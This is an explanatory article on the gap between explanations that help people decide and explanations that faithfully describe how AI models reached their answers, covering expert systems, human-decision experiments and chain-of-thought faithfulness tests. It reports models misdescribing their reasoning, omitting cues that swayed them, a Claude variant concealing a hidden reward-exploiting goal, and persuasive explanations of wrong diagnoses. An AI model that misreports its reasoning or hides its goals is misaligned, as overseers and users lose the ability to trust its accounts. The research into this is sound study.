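# Useful versus Faithful Explanations: When What Helps People Decide Differs from How the Model Reasoned

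## What makes an explanation useful, and what makes it faithful

AI systems that answer questions or recommend decisions can often explain their answers, and people judge those explanations by two standards. An explanation is useful if it helps the reader decide correctly, and faithful if it accurately represents what led the system to its answer. These properties are separate, so training a system for one does not automatically produce the other.

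Addition gives a simple example of the difference. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a language model, a program that Anthropic trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how it adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum roughly, while a parallel path works out the last digit exactly. The two paths then combine to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, its explanation was the method children learn at school, carrying the 1.

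The explanation is very useful to a reader who wants to know whether 95 is right, because she can check every step herself. She can add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add it to 3 and 5 to reach 95. But the explanation is wrong about what the model did. Anthropic suggests that the model may have learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide and so developed its own method.

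The evidence for this is good but partial. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), used circuit tracing, a technique that links concepts inside the model into pathways from input to output. Anthropic acknowledges that the technique captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found similar evidence in three mid-sized language models, which represent numbers along a helix, a kind of spiral. On their account, the models add by manipulating these helices, a method that is also very different from carrying the 1.

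### Usefulness, faithfulness and plausibility

The recipient of an explanation is the person who reads it and then makes a decision or judgement. An explanation is useful to the extent that it makes the recipient's decisions on the task more accurate. Suppose loan officers decide 70 cases in 100 correctly when they see only a model's recommendation, and 78 when they also see its explanation, so the explanation adds eight percentage points. A misleading explanation can lower accuracy. The same explanation might also add nothing for more experienced officers, so it makes little sense to call an explanation useful without saying who it helps and with what task.

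Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what led the model to its output. It does not depend on who receives the explanation. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) takes this definition from Jacovi and Goldberg and contrasts faithfulness with plausibility. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is useful or faithful.

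The sum above is a case of usefulness without faithfulness. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s that reasoned from several hundred hand-written rules, illustrates the reverse. One rule barred it from prescribing tetracycline to children under seven. Following William Clancey, Southwick (1991) points out in *Explaining reasoning* that the rule is baffling unless one knows that the drug discolours young children's teeth. If MYCIN cites the rule to explain why it chose another antibiotic, the explanation is faithful. But a doctor who doesn't know about the teeth can't tell whether to set the rule aside for a child with a dangerous infection. Telling her about the teeth would help her a great deal, but it would not describe anything the program did.

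Agarwal and colleagues give an example of explanations that are plausible but not faithful. They asked a model whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" was believable, with option A for no and option B for yes. The model chose B and explained that throw-ins are common in football and that a player as skilled as Silva could well take one. The experimenters then swapped the labels. The model chose B again, which now meant the sentence was not believable, and explained that throws usually fall to goalkeepers or defenders, not to midfielders like Silva. Either explanation might satisfy a reader who saw it alone, but neither mentions the order of the options, which was the only thing that had changed. "I picked B because it came second" would probably have been closer to the truth, but it would not have convinced readers.

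Plausibility also differs from usefulness. The second explanation about Silva could persuade someone who knows little about football to accept a wrong answer, which would make it plausible but harmful. Suppose a model solves 2x + 5 = 15, gives the answer 10, and explains that it subtracted 5 from both sides. A reader notices that the model never divided by 2, rejects the answer and gets 5. The explanation helped her because it failed to convince her. Southwick drew this distinction when he warned that some explanations leave a user happy with a conclusion without giving her what she would need to refute it. He judged an explanation by whether the user could act on the conclusion or refute it, which is close to usefulness as defined here.

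Many writers want explanations to have all of these qualities. Agarwal and colleagues cite Liao and Vaughan's proposal that a good explanation should at least be relatively faithful, understandable to the user and useful for the user's goals. They add that how much each requirement matters depends on the application.

### How language models come to explain themselves

A language model learns its methods in training rather than having them written by hand. These methods take the form of billions of computations for every word it produces, which its developers cannot simply read. Researchers therefore have no record of the true reasoning to compare an explanation with, and they mostly rely on indirect tests, such as altering the input and checking whether the answer changes.

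A self-explanation is an explanation that a language model writes about its own output. One example is the description of carrying the 1, which the model wrote after it had answered. A chain of thought is reasoning text that the model writes before its answer. If a problem says that John has five apples and gives two to Jane, a model may write 5 − 2 = 3 before answering 3. Writing out the steps often improves the answers to harder problems. Readers may mistake this text for the reasoning itself because it comes before the answer.

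Anthropic found that Claude's chain of thought sometimes describes its reasoning accurately and sometimes badly misdescribes it. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its internal activity included the intermediate step that its chain of thought described, the square root of 64. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had run a calculation, but the researchers found no sign that it had. In other runs, they gave Claude a hint about the answer, which is an example of a cue, or information in the input that may sway the model. Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hint, finding intermediate steps that would lead to the number it contained.

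Training shapes explanations as well as answers. After the initial training on text, developers usually train a language model further by reinforcement learning, which gives each output a score, called the reward, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. People cannot score every output, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to do the scoring. Reward models have biases, and a language model can learn to produce outputs that those biases favor. Anthropic's researchers studied a version of Claude that had been trained to do this as a hidden goal. The model tended not to reveal the goal when they asked about it directly, but they found traces of it in the model's internal activity.

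Explanations matter most where an AI recommends and a person decides. A doctor, for example, sees a suggested diagnosis, reads the reasons for it, and accepts or overrides it. She can go wrong by accepting bad advice or by refusing good advice. Lacave and Díez (2004) write in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* that without an explanation, users cannot reject a wrong recommendation and hesitate to accept a right one. An explanation that only makes the doctor more inclined to agree helps her avoid refusing good advice, but it doesn't protect her from accepting bad advice.

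### Expert systems and reconstructive explanation

Lacave and Díez were writing about expert systems, programs that reason from rules engineers have collected from human specialists. The gap between useful and faithful explanations first became a research problem in work on these systems.

As a debugging aid, MYCIN could print an English translation of whatever rule it was evaluating. Southwick recounts how its designers expanded this into a full explanation facility, which kept a trace of every rule the program used. When MYCIN prompted the user for information, she could type WHY to see the rules that had led to the question. If she doubted a conclusion, she could type HOW to see the rules behind it. Many later systems, including commercial ones, followed much the same pattern.

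A trace like this is about as faithful as an explanation gets, and it is what an engineer needs to find a faulty rule. But it disappointed the people who were meant to act on the advice. Novices got the same explanation as the system's designer. It included the programmers' variable names and housekeeping rules that existed only to make the program faster. It left out the justifications, like the one about teeth, because the rules had never contained them. Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues conclude in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* that paraphrasing a program's chain of reasoning does not make it easy for a person to understand.

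Wick and Thompson (1989), in *Reconstructive Explanation*, proposed treating explanation as a problem in its own right, and they developed the idea in *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992). The expert system does its work as before, and a separate process then builds the explanation. In their prototype, REX, the expert system outputs a set of clues about its reasoning, and a filter selects which ones to pass on. An explanation module with its own knowledge of the domain then looks for concepts that justify those clues. A final component puts the result into ordinary language, and the user reads a causal chain from the input data to the conclusion.

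The reconstructed explanation keeps the data, the conclusion and some intermediate points from the actual reasoning. It adds domain knowledge that the expert system may never have used, and it may put everything in a new order. Southwick's example of a car-repair program illustrates this, though he did not write it with REX in mind. The program's trace amounts to "the engine spluttered, and a rule links spluttering to the fuel filter". A reconstructed explanation could keep the spluttering and the filter and add that a clogged filter stops petrol from reaching the carburettor, so the engine dies. The driver would then understand the fault, although the program may have contained nothing about how petrol flows. Barzilay and colleagues object that the explanation module has to repeat much of the reasoning that the expert system has already done.

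Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, distinguished the line of reasoning, which the expert system followed, from the line of explanation, which the explanation process produced afterwards. He thought human experts work similarly. They don't remember every step of how they solved a problem, so when asked, they combine what they remember with related knowledge, such as from textbooks. He suggested that this freedom to depart from the original reasoning may be part of why human explanations are so good. He also thought that when a system's real strategy is too complicated for the user, the explanation could substitute a simpler one.

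Claude's account of its addition looks very much like that substitution, because Claude uses an unfamiliar method but describes a familiar one. Wick and Thompson built their substitution on purpose, however, and their system let its operators set how closely the explanation had to follow the trace. As far as anyone can tell, Claude's arose in training without a designer choosing it, and the reader isn't told about it.

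Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, went further and dropped the trace altogether. Their tool, RIETO, justified finished plans for cutting metal parts on a lathe. It searched textbook rules and expert advice for whatever supported the detail the user asked about. If the user asked why the plan called for a cutting insert of size 15, RIETO displayed a recommendation to use a square insert of that size for a certain kind of cut and, on request, named the textbook it came from. Kühn and Birk held that end users mainly need an argument like this, which gives reasons why an answer is right, while engineers need a report of what led the system to the answer.

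They also asked whether a purely reconstructed explanation deceives the user. They fully accepted this objection for system developers, who have to verify that the program works correctly, but rejected it for end users, who most need an accurate picture of how good the plan is. Users come to harm when either the proposed plan or the plan that the arguments favour is far from the one that would work best in practice. The gap between the proposed plan and the one that the arguments favour matters less to them. RIETO could also provide evidence against a plan by showing the user the applicable rules when they pointed to a different value.

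The defence has some force, but it assumes that arguments drawn from the whole store of knowledge will favour better plans than the planning program finds, an assumption Kühn and Birk call reasonable. It also depends on the planner and explainer being separate. When a language model explains its own answer, the same model produces both, so an error in the answer can easily carry over into the argument for it. Others in the field did not want to give up faithfulness. Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, held that an explanation had to reflect the program's actual knowledge and reasoning to be trusted.

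An engineer who doubted one of REX's explanations could print the expert system's trace and compare the two. Nobody can yet do that for most of what a language model writes, which makes the old disagreement harder to settle and leaves two questions open. The first is whether people should accept an explanation that helps them decide correctly but misstates how the model reached its conclusion. The answer to this may depend on whether they can check the model's conclusion themselves, as they can with a sum but often can't with a diagnosis. The second is whether training can make explanations both useful and faithful, since developers can score a person's decisions much more easily than they can score how well an explanation matches a computation that no one has fully traced.

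## Measuring usefulness by the decisions people make

To measure how much an explanation improves people's decisions, researchers need to compare the decisions that similar people make on the same cases with and without it, and they need to know the right answers. Many have instead asked people how much they liked or trusted an explanation, which is easier but comes closer to measuring plausibility. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, cite two experiments by Buçinca and colleagues that show the problem with this. In one, people's trust and preferences did not predict how well they decided. In the other, the design that helped people most received the lowest ratings.

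### Three values of an explanation

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses decision theory to define usefulness precisely. In the paper, a decision task has a state of the world that the person doesn't know, a probability for each possible state, a set of actions she can choose from, and a utility function u(a, s) that scores action a when the true state is s. In the main example, a physician decides whether to order a biopsy. Ordering one scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if he doesn't. Not ordering one scores a fixed amount between 0 and 1, because nobody learns whether he has the disease.

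They compare real people with an ideal decision-maker, who knows all the probabilities and always takes the action with the highest expected score. If she sees some information V before acting, she can expect to score

R(V) = E[ max over a of E( u(a, s) | V ) ]

In words, she takes the best action for each thing she might see, and R(V) is her average score. If she sees nothing about the individual case, the best she can do is treat every case alike, and her score is R(∅). Guo and colleagues then define three quantities:

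- theoretical value = R(X) − R(∅), where X is everything the person can see about the case
- human-complementary value = R(X) − R(H), where H is the decisions people make without the explanation
- behavioural value = B(with) − B(without), where B is the average score of real people with or without the explanation

R(X) is the theoretical benchmark, which no one with the same information can beat on average. R(H) is what the ideal decision-maker would score if she saw only people's decisions. When a right decision scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the behavioural value equals usefulness.

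The loan officers in the earlier example decide 70 cases in 100 correctly with only a model's recommendation and 78 with its explanation. If approving every loan would be right 60 times in 100 and perfect use of the files would be right 90 times, the theoretical value is 30 points. If the ideal decision-maker could do no better with the officers' decisions than to follow them, R(H) is 70 and the human-complementary value is 20. The behavioural value is 8, so the explanation provides less than half of the available improvement. Researchers can estimate the theoretical value before they show anyone an explanation, and they can get the human-complementary value from a small trial without explanations. If either value is close to zero, no explanation could help much on that task.

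Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation can't help an ideal decision-maker who sees everything the model saw. An explanation computed from the case and the model's prediction contains no new information for someone who already has both. Among people who see everything the model saw, an explanation can therefore help only those who don't make full use of that information on their own, such as the doctor who doesn't know that tetracycline discolours young children's teeth. An ideal decision-maker would already have allowed for that risk.

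None of these formulas includes how the model reached its prediction. Guo and colleagues intend this, and they describe faithfulness as neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to improve people's understanding. They reanalyzed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Heatmaps highlighting the words that seemed to matter most to a model's prediction raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points. Heatmaps highlighting random words raised it by 7 points, and the uncertainty ranges of the two results overlap. Random highlights contain no information about the model, so their benefit must have come from something else. Perhaps people read the reviews more closely or were more willing to go along with the prediction.

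Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. None of the four kinds of explanation raised accuracy by more than about 1 point, and one lowered it by 2 points on the beer reviews. The explanations contained almost no information that people's own decisions didn't already reflect, so researchers could have predicted the result from a trial without explanations. Similar results are common, and Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that adding explanations did not significantly improve AI-assisted decisions.

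### An early attempt to train for usefulness

Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, tried both to measure usefulness and to train for it. They worked mainly with StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require combining several facts. Five people answered each question, read a rationale (a self-explanation by one of three language models) and answered again. Joshi and colleagues called the rationale useful if the majority answer went from wrong to right, and not useful if the majority answer was wrong after people read it. If the majority was right both times, they labeled the rationale unsure, since it might have made no difference.

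About 18% of the rationales were classed as useful, 35% as not useful and 47% as unsure. These shares do not give the net change in accuracy, because the "not useful" group combines people who were wrong all along with people who changed a right answer to a wrong one after reading the rationale. No comparison group answered twice without reading a rationale, so some people may have corrected themselves simply by thinking again.

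A rationale could be useful even when it was factually wrong. One question was whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, which flourished in the 1920s. A rationale that Joshi and colleagues list as useful dates the movement to the late 1600s and gives Capone's birth year as 1888. The reader correctly concludes that he could have read them.

A model's accuracy had almost no correlation with whether its rationales helped (0.035 on a scale from 0, for no association, to 1). T5-large was the most accurate model, answering 67% of the questions correctly, but it had the lowest share of useful rationales (15%) and the highest share that were not useful (44%). GPT-3 answered 60% correctly, and 20% of its rationales were useful. Developers who train only for correct answers therefore can't count on also getting useful explanations.

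Asking people about every rationale during training would have been too slow and expensive, so Joshi and colleagues looked for a substitute. They noticed that a useful rationale also helped people with related questions. These included rewordings of the original question, versions with the opposite answer, and new questions that called for similar reasoning. They built a reward called GEN-U on this observation, with small language models in place of people. The models answer each related question with and without the rationale, which gets

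- 1 if the answer is right with the rationale and wrong without it
- 0 if the answer is right both ways
- −1 if the answer is wrong with the rationale

GEN-U is the score that occurs most often across the related questions. It correlated with usefulness to people at 0.227, much more strongly than the model's accuracy did, but Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that this is still low.

They then trained T5-large to write rationales that earned a higher GEN-U. In tests with people, the share of useful rationales rose from 15.06% to 17.01%. The share that were not useful fell by about 4 points, which helped readers more than the rise in useful ones, but the model's own accuracy fell by 2 points. The weak reward may partly explain the small gain, since a model trained on GEN-U learns to write rationales that help other language models, and what helps them only roughly predicts what helps people.

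### Training against a simulator of human decisions

Shu and colleagues based their reward on a large record of real decisions. The task was to tell whether a short Reddit post came from a person or an AI. They collected 2,260 posts from before the release of ChatGPT and had GPT-5.4 summarise each one, then write a new post from the summary. The explanations were short lists of hints, each beginning "Look for", that directed the reader to features of the post without giving a verdict.

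Over four months, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions on 2,712 of these posts, with hints from three leading language models. They were right 51.3% of the time, hardly better than chance. They recognised 61.2% of the human posts but only 41.2% of the AI posts.

Shu and colleagues used these decisions to train a simulator, which predicts how likely readers are to answer "AI" when they see a given post with given hints. It averages the predictions of five small neural networks, whose input is the internal representation of the post and hints from another language model, Qwen 3.6. The simulator correctly predicted 71.0% of individual decisions on posts that were not in its training data. The highest achievable accuracy was about 72.9%, because people answer differently even when they see the same post and hints. A version given only the posts was correct 60.8% of the time, so the hints clearly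 affected what people decided.

The simulator then served as the reward model for training Qwen 3.6 to write better hints. The model wrote eight sets of hints for each post, and the simulator estimated q, the probability that a reader of each set would answer correctly. The reward was

r = max(1 + log q, −5)

Hints that would lead 90% of readers to the right answer receive a reward of about 0.89, while hints that leave readers at 50% receive 0.31. If only 10% of readers would answer correctly, the reward is −1.30, so the penalty for badly misleading hints is larger than the reward for good ones. Training made the model more likely to write the sets of hints that scored above the average for their group of eight. It also included small penalties for length and for differing too much from the original model.

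In the final experiment, 693 people made 7,455 decisions on 678 posts that had played no part in training. Those who read the new hints were right an estimated 63.7% of the time. The other participants read hints from models that Shu and colleagues had trained in different ways:

- 55.1% were right with hints trained on a simulator of a language model's decisions instead of people's
- 54.6% were right with hints from a model rewarded for its own correct verdicts
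- 51.0% were right with hints trained on the preferences of an AI judge

The model rewarded for its own verdicts got 85.7% of them right in testing, so its readers benefited very little from its skill. Like Joshi and colleagues' results, this suggests that a model's ability to answer is a poor predictor of its ability to help someone else answer.

The improvement over the other hints is substantial, and it was measured in real people's decisions. But the final experiment had no group that saw the posts without hints. Even the 51.3% from the first round came from people who had hints, and those hints might have made their decisions worse. The experiment therefore shows which training method worked best, but not how much the hints helped compared with having none.

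Shu and colleagues report no measure of faithfulness. They also did not ask the model trained on human decisions for a verdict, so its hints had no stated answer to explain. The reward depends only on whether the reader is likely to decide correctly. It does not directly penalise a model for misreporting how it reached a conclusion, and might even favour misreporting.

It is also unclear how the hints helped. Shu and colleagues point out that a hint can imply an answer without stating it. In their example, the supposed author of an AI-written post is "pumped but pretty nervous too" about a new job. A hint could describe this phrase as "neatly balanced emotional contrasts", which suggests an AI, or as "informal emotive language", which suggests a person. In the first round of data, people judged AI-written posts correctly 65.3% of the time when the hints' wording suggested an AI, and 37.3%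 when it suggested a person.

The trained model's hints are often like this. Its hints for one AI-written post about a student project include "carefully balanced disclaimers" and "smooth, progressively structured sentences". Its hints for a human-written post about unemployment include "grammatical awkwardness". A reader could judge these features for herself by rereading the post, or just take "smooth" to mean AI and "awkward" to mean human.

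### Checking and deferring

An explanation can raise the accuracy of people's decisions by helping them check whether the AI's answer is right, or by leading them to accept the answer because it comes with an explanation. Average accuracy doesn't show which has happened, so researchers need to look separately at the cases where the AI is wrong. In those cases, an explanation that helps people check should make them more accurate, while one that only makes them accept more answers should make them less accurate.

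Deferring is sometimes sensible. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) says a clinician defers when she gives an AI's recommendation more weight than her own assessment, and that whether she should depends on how good the recommendation is and on her grounds for accepting it. Some explanations don't clearly support either deferring or verifying. Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only when people can use them to verify the AI's answer. Guo and colleagues disagree because, for example, learning that a model is unreliable may lead people to make better use of their own knowledge.

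*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how explanations affect people when an AI is right and when it is wrong. In the study, 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs of skin showed melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without an AI's diagnosis, which was right for 10 and wrong for 2. Some saw only the diagnosis and the AI's confidence in it. Others read an explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, and two other groups saw heatmaps or similar pictures.

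A separate model made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V wrote reasons for it whether it was right or wrong. Its explanations were therefore arguments for the diagnosis, not reports of how the other model reached it, much like RIETO's justifications of finished lathe plans. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with decisions made without AI. The last row is the second row minus the first, which shows what the explanation added.

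| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 12 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Diagnosis and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |
| Added by the explanation | +4.8 | −6.5 | +2.9 |

This is the pattern that deferring would produce. The explanations made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, and accuracy rose overall because the AI was usually right. If p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, the average effect of the diagnosis and explanation together is

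13.4p − 21.1(1 − p)

This is positive when p is above 21.1/34.5, or about 61%. With 10 of 12 diagnoses right, it is about 7.7 points, which matches the reported average. The same calculation for the explanation alone gives a threshold of about 58%, but that figure is less certain because it comes from comparing different groups of people. After statistical adjustment, the explanation's added benefit when the AI was right and its added harm when the AI was wrong were not significant separately, but the explanation did significantly widen the gap between the two cases.

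The thresholds assume that people would respond to a less accurate AI in the same way, which they might not if they noticed its mistakes. They also count all errors equally, although missing a melanoma is much worse than worrying about a harmless mole. Most of the improvement in the experiment came from judgments of harmless moles. Under these assumptions, an AI that was wrong a third of the time would still raise average accuracy by about 2 points if it came with such explanations. A developer who looked only at the average would call the explanations useful, even though they made people worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

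The participants were right 69.7% of the time without AI and 75.8% with it, averaged over all the kinds of explanation. They would have been right 83.3% of the time if they had copied every AI diagnosis. But someone who copies every diagnosis can't catch the AI's errors, and catching errors is usually the reason for having a person make the decision.

The wrong explanations persuaded people, although Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely described features that weren't there. Instead, it often relied on features that were ambiguous or only partly visible. In one case, the AI had mistaken an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V explained that one half of the mole did not match the other. Asymmetry is a real warning sign for melanoma, so the argument would sound reasonable to someone who couldn't judge how much asymmetry matters. When the AI was wrong, the explanations also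 weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care doctors the harder task of naming the skin condition themselves. Wrong diagnoses from the AI barely affected the doctors' accuracy. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu as saying that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against her training, while a non-expert uses the explanation to form an opinion.

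That may well be right, but the doctors' first choice was correct only 11.5% of the time without AI, so they had few correct answers to change to wrong ones. Medical students doing the same task relied on the AI more than the doctors did, which supports Xu's account. But the explanations did not make the doctors more accurate than the diagnosis alone did. Their accuracy rose by 17.7 points with the explanations and by 25.8 with the diagnosis alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations did make the doctors' confidence match their accuracy more closely.

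An experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, came closer to showing that people check an AI's answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw only the AI's answers were right 48.5% of the time, and those who also read a language model's explanations were right 72.5% of the time. The AI alone was right 60% of the time, so people could not have reached 72.5% just by deferring to it. With explanations, people answered correctly 89.2% of the time when the AI was right and 47.5% of the time when it was wrong. Both rates were the highest among all the kinds of help tested, though people still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

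## Measuring faithfulness to the model's reasoning

Researchers can score a person's decision against the right answer, but they have no record of a model's true reasoning to score an explanation against. A full account of that reasoning would have to explain all the numbers inside the model, which Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, consider incomprehensible to people. Every test of faithfulness therefore measures a proxy, something researchers expect to correlate with faithfulness.

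Most of these proxies use counterfactual inputs, which are altered versions of an input used to test whether the model's answer changes. In an example from *Would this change your answer?*, by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), the language model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, its explanation wrongly described randomNum(10, 2) as returning whole numbers from 2 to 9, when the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. After Karvonen and colleagues renamed max and min to a and b, which doesn't change what the program does, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts. An explanation that attributed the error to the misleading names would therefore have been correct about the cause, though the experiment doesn't show what the model computed when it processed them.

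Tools that describe a model's internal activity can't yet replace such experiments. Karvonen and colleagues gave another language model three of these tools and asked it to predict whether edits like this one would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better than when it had only the conversation. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them.

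### The cue test

The cue test checks whether an explanation mentions an influence that the researchers planted themselves. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, set it out in roughly these steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer, say B.
2. Pick one of the other options at random, say D, and ask again with a cue that points to it, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D.
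3. If the model doesn't switch to D, leave the question out.
4. If it does switch, check whether its explanation mentions the cue. Count the explanation as faithful if it does and unfaithful if it doesn't.

The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose explanations mention the cue. Only the cue differs between the two questions, so it probably caused the switch, just as the order of the options probably determined the model's answers about David Silva's throw-in.

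Results vary widely between models. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 reasoning models with six kinds of cue and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword search also found mentions of the cue in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only about 28.6% of their answer text, so someone who reads only the answer would miss most of these mentions.

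The rate also depends on how mentions are judged. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), a companion paper by Young, applied three methods to the same 10,276 switched answers. A keyword search gave a rate of 74.4%. Adding language models as judges raised it to 82.6%, because they found mentions that the keywords had missed. Another judge, Claude Sonnet, gave 69.7% under a stricter standard, which required the cue to play a real part in the stated reasoning. For one model, the last two methods differed by 30.6 percentage points. Comparing rates from different experiments is therefore risky. Young notes that an earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1 at 39%, 20 points below Chua and Evans's figure, but the two teams measured it differently.

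Another problem is that the test works only on models that cues can sway. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that susceptibility to cues is becoming less common as models improve, which leaves fewer switched answers to examine. The test could not give a faithfulness rate for a model that ignored every cue, although that model's explanations could still misstate its reasoning in other ways.

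### Whether an explanation can leave the cue out

Zaman and Srivastava agree that models often fail to mention cues. In their cue tests on three small models, at least 80% of the explanations left the cue out. But they argue that this omission doesn't make an explanation unfaithful, because a short text can't include everything that influenced an answer. An explanation that leaves out the cue may be incomplete but otherwise accurate.

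They supported this with three kinds of experiment. The first applied other faithfulness tests to the explanations that had failed the cue test. One test replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots and counts the explanation as faithful if the answer changes, since the model must have relied on the text. By this measure, up to 60% of the failed explanations were faithful in some settings. Another test makes the model unlearn a single step of its reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. For one of the models, at least half of the explanations that could be tested this way passed.

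In the second experiment, Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 explanations for each question and estimated the probability that at least one of k explanations would mention the cue. With the professor cue, this probability reached nearly 90% for one model when k was 16, but stayed below 50% for the other two. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, because a model hiding the cue wouldn't mention it however often they asked.

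A high figure for 16 attempts is compatible with a low figure for one, however. If each explanation has a 13% chance of mentioning the cue, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.13)^16 ≈ 0.89

A doctor normally reads one explanation rather than 16, so in this example she would have only a 13% chance of learning about the cue. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that the measure might only be picking out occasional faithful explanations. They reply that, in that case, the figure should rise similarly for every kind of cue, whereas it stayed almost flat for cues hidden in the question's formatting. But it would also stay flat if the models hardly ever mentioned those cues.

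The third experiment asked whether the chain of thought carries the cue's influence to the answer. Let p be the probability that the model gives the answer the cue points to. Zaman and Srivastava measured two effects on average across questions:

- direct effect = p(cue, original reasoning) − p(no cue, original reasoning)
- indirect effect = p(no cue, new reasoning) − p(no cue, original reasoning)

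The new reasoning is the chain of thought that the model wrote when it saw the cue. To measure the indirect effect, the researchers removed the cue from the question but kept this chain of thought, which never mentioned the cue. With the professor cue, the chain of thought alone still changed the probability of the cued answer for every model and task. So part of the cue's effect on the answer came through the chain of thought, and the model had not written it only to justify a decision it had already made.

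These experiments show that an explanation that fails the cue test can still be evidence about the model, but they don't show that omitting the cue is harmless. In the mediation experiment, the cue led the model to write an argument for D, and the argument then helped lead it to D. Someone reading that argument sees a real cause of the answer but doesn't learn that the model would probably have argued for B without the professor's opinion. The cue test detects this omission but doesn't measure whether the rest of the explanation is accurate, and Chua and Evans describe it as measuring only one aspect of faithfulness.

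The judge in Zaman and Srivastava's experiments was also poor at spotting mentions of the cue. It found only 31% of them, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. Zaman and Srivastava repeated their comparison with the other faithfulness tests using only explanations that contained no words from the cue, and their conclusions held.

### Planting a mistake in the reasoning

Han and colleagues' RFEval tests the chain of thought by interfering with the text itself. It contains 7,186 problems in seven areas, including code, mathematics and law, each with a piece of plausible but flawed reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. The researchers insert the flawed reasoning at the start of the model's chain of thought, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. They count the model's reasoning as faithful on a problem if it meets three conditions:

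- without the insertion, the reasoning and the final answer agree, or the model gives a reason for changing its mind
- with the insertion, the whole text is consistent in the same way
- the insertion changes the conclusion of the model's own reasoning, its final answer, or both

Across 12 openly available reasoning models, 49.7% of the results were unfaithful, mostly because they failed the second condition. A typical failure is a silent correction, in which the model continues with the flawed reasoning and then gives a different answer without saying why. Something other than the written reasoning must have produced that answer. Models were faithful on 24% of the coding problems and 28% of the mathematics problems, but on 70% of the legal ones. Han and colleagues suggest that legal questions allow several defensible lines of argument, whereas a mistake in a calculation has to be corrected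 somewhere before the model can finish.

They found no reliable link between accuracy and faithfulness. The correlation was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.31) after they adjusted for differences between models and tasks. Accuracy was also a poor guide to usefulness in Joshi and colleagues' experiment.

RFEval's design may contribute to this result. Han and colleagues note that a model that faithfully follows the planted reasoning will give a wrong answer. Their definition also appears to count a model as unfaithful if it openly points out the mistake and returns to its original answer, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed. Both features make a positive link between accuracy and faithfulness harder to detect, and the confidence interval is wide enough to include a modest positive link.

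### Predicting the model's other answers

Simulatability is how well someone who has read an explanation can predict the model's answers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two ways to test this. In forward simulation, the reader predicts the model's answer to the input being explained. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees the input, the answer and the explanation, then predicts the model's answer to an altered input. Counterfactual simulation is harder to pass without understanding the model's reasoning, because an explanation can easily reveal the answer it explains.

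Mayne and colleagues used counterfactual simulation to test 18 language models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. In one task, the model reads a description of a patient, decides whether he has heart disease and explains its decision. The researchers then choose a second patient from the same dataset who differs from the first in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. Another language model, the predictor, sees both descriptions and the model's answer about the first patient. It predicts the model's answer about the second, once without the explanation and once with it. The predictor is correct if it matches the model's actual answer, even if that answer is medically wrong.

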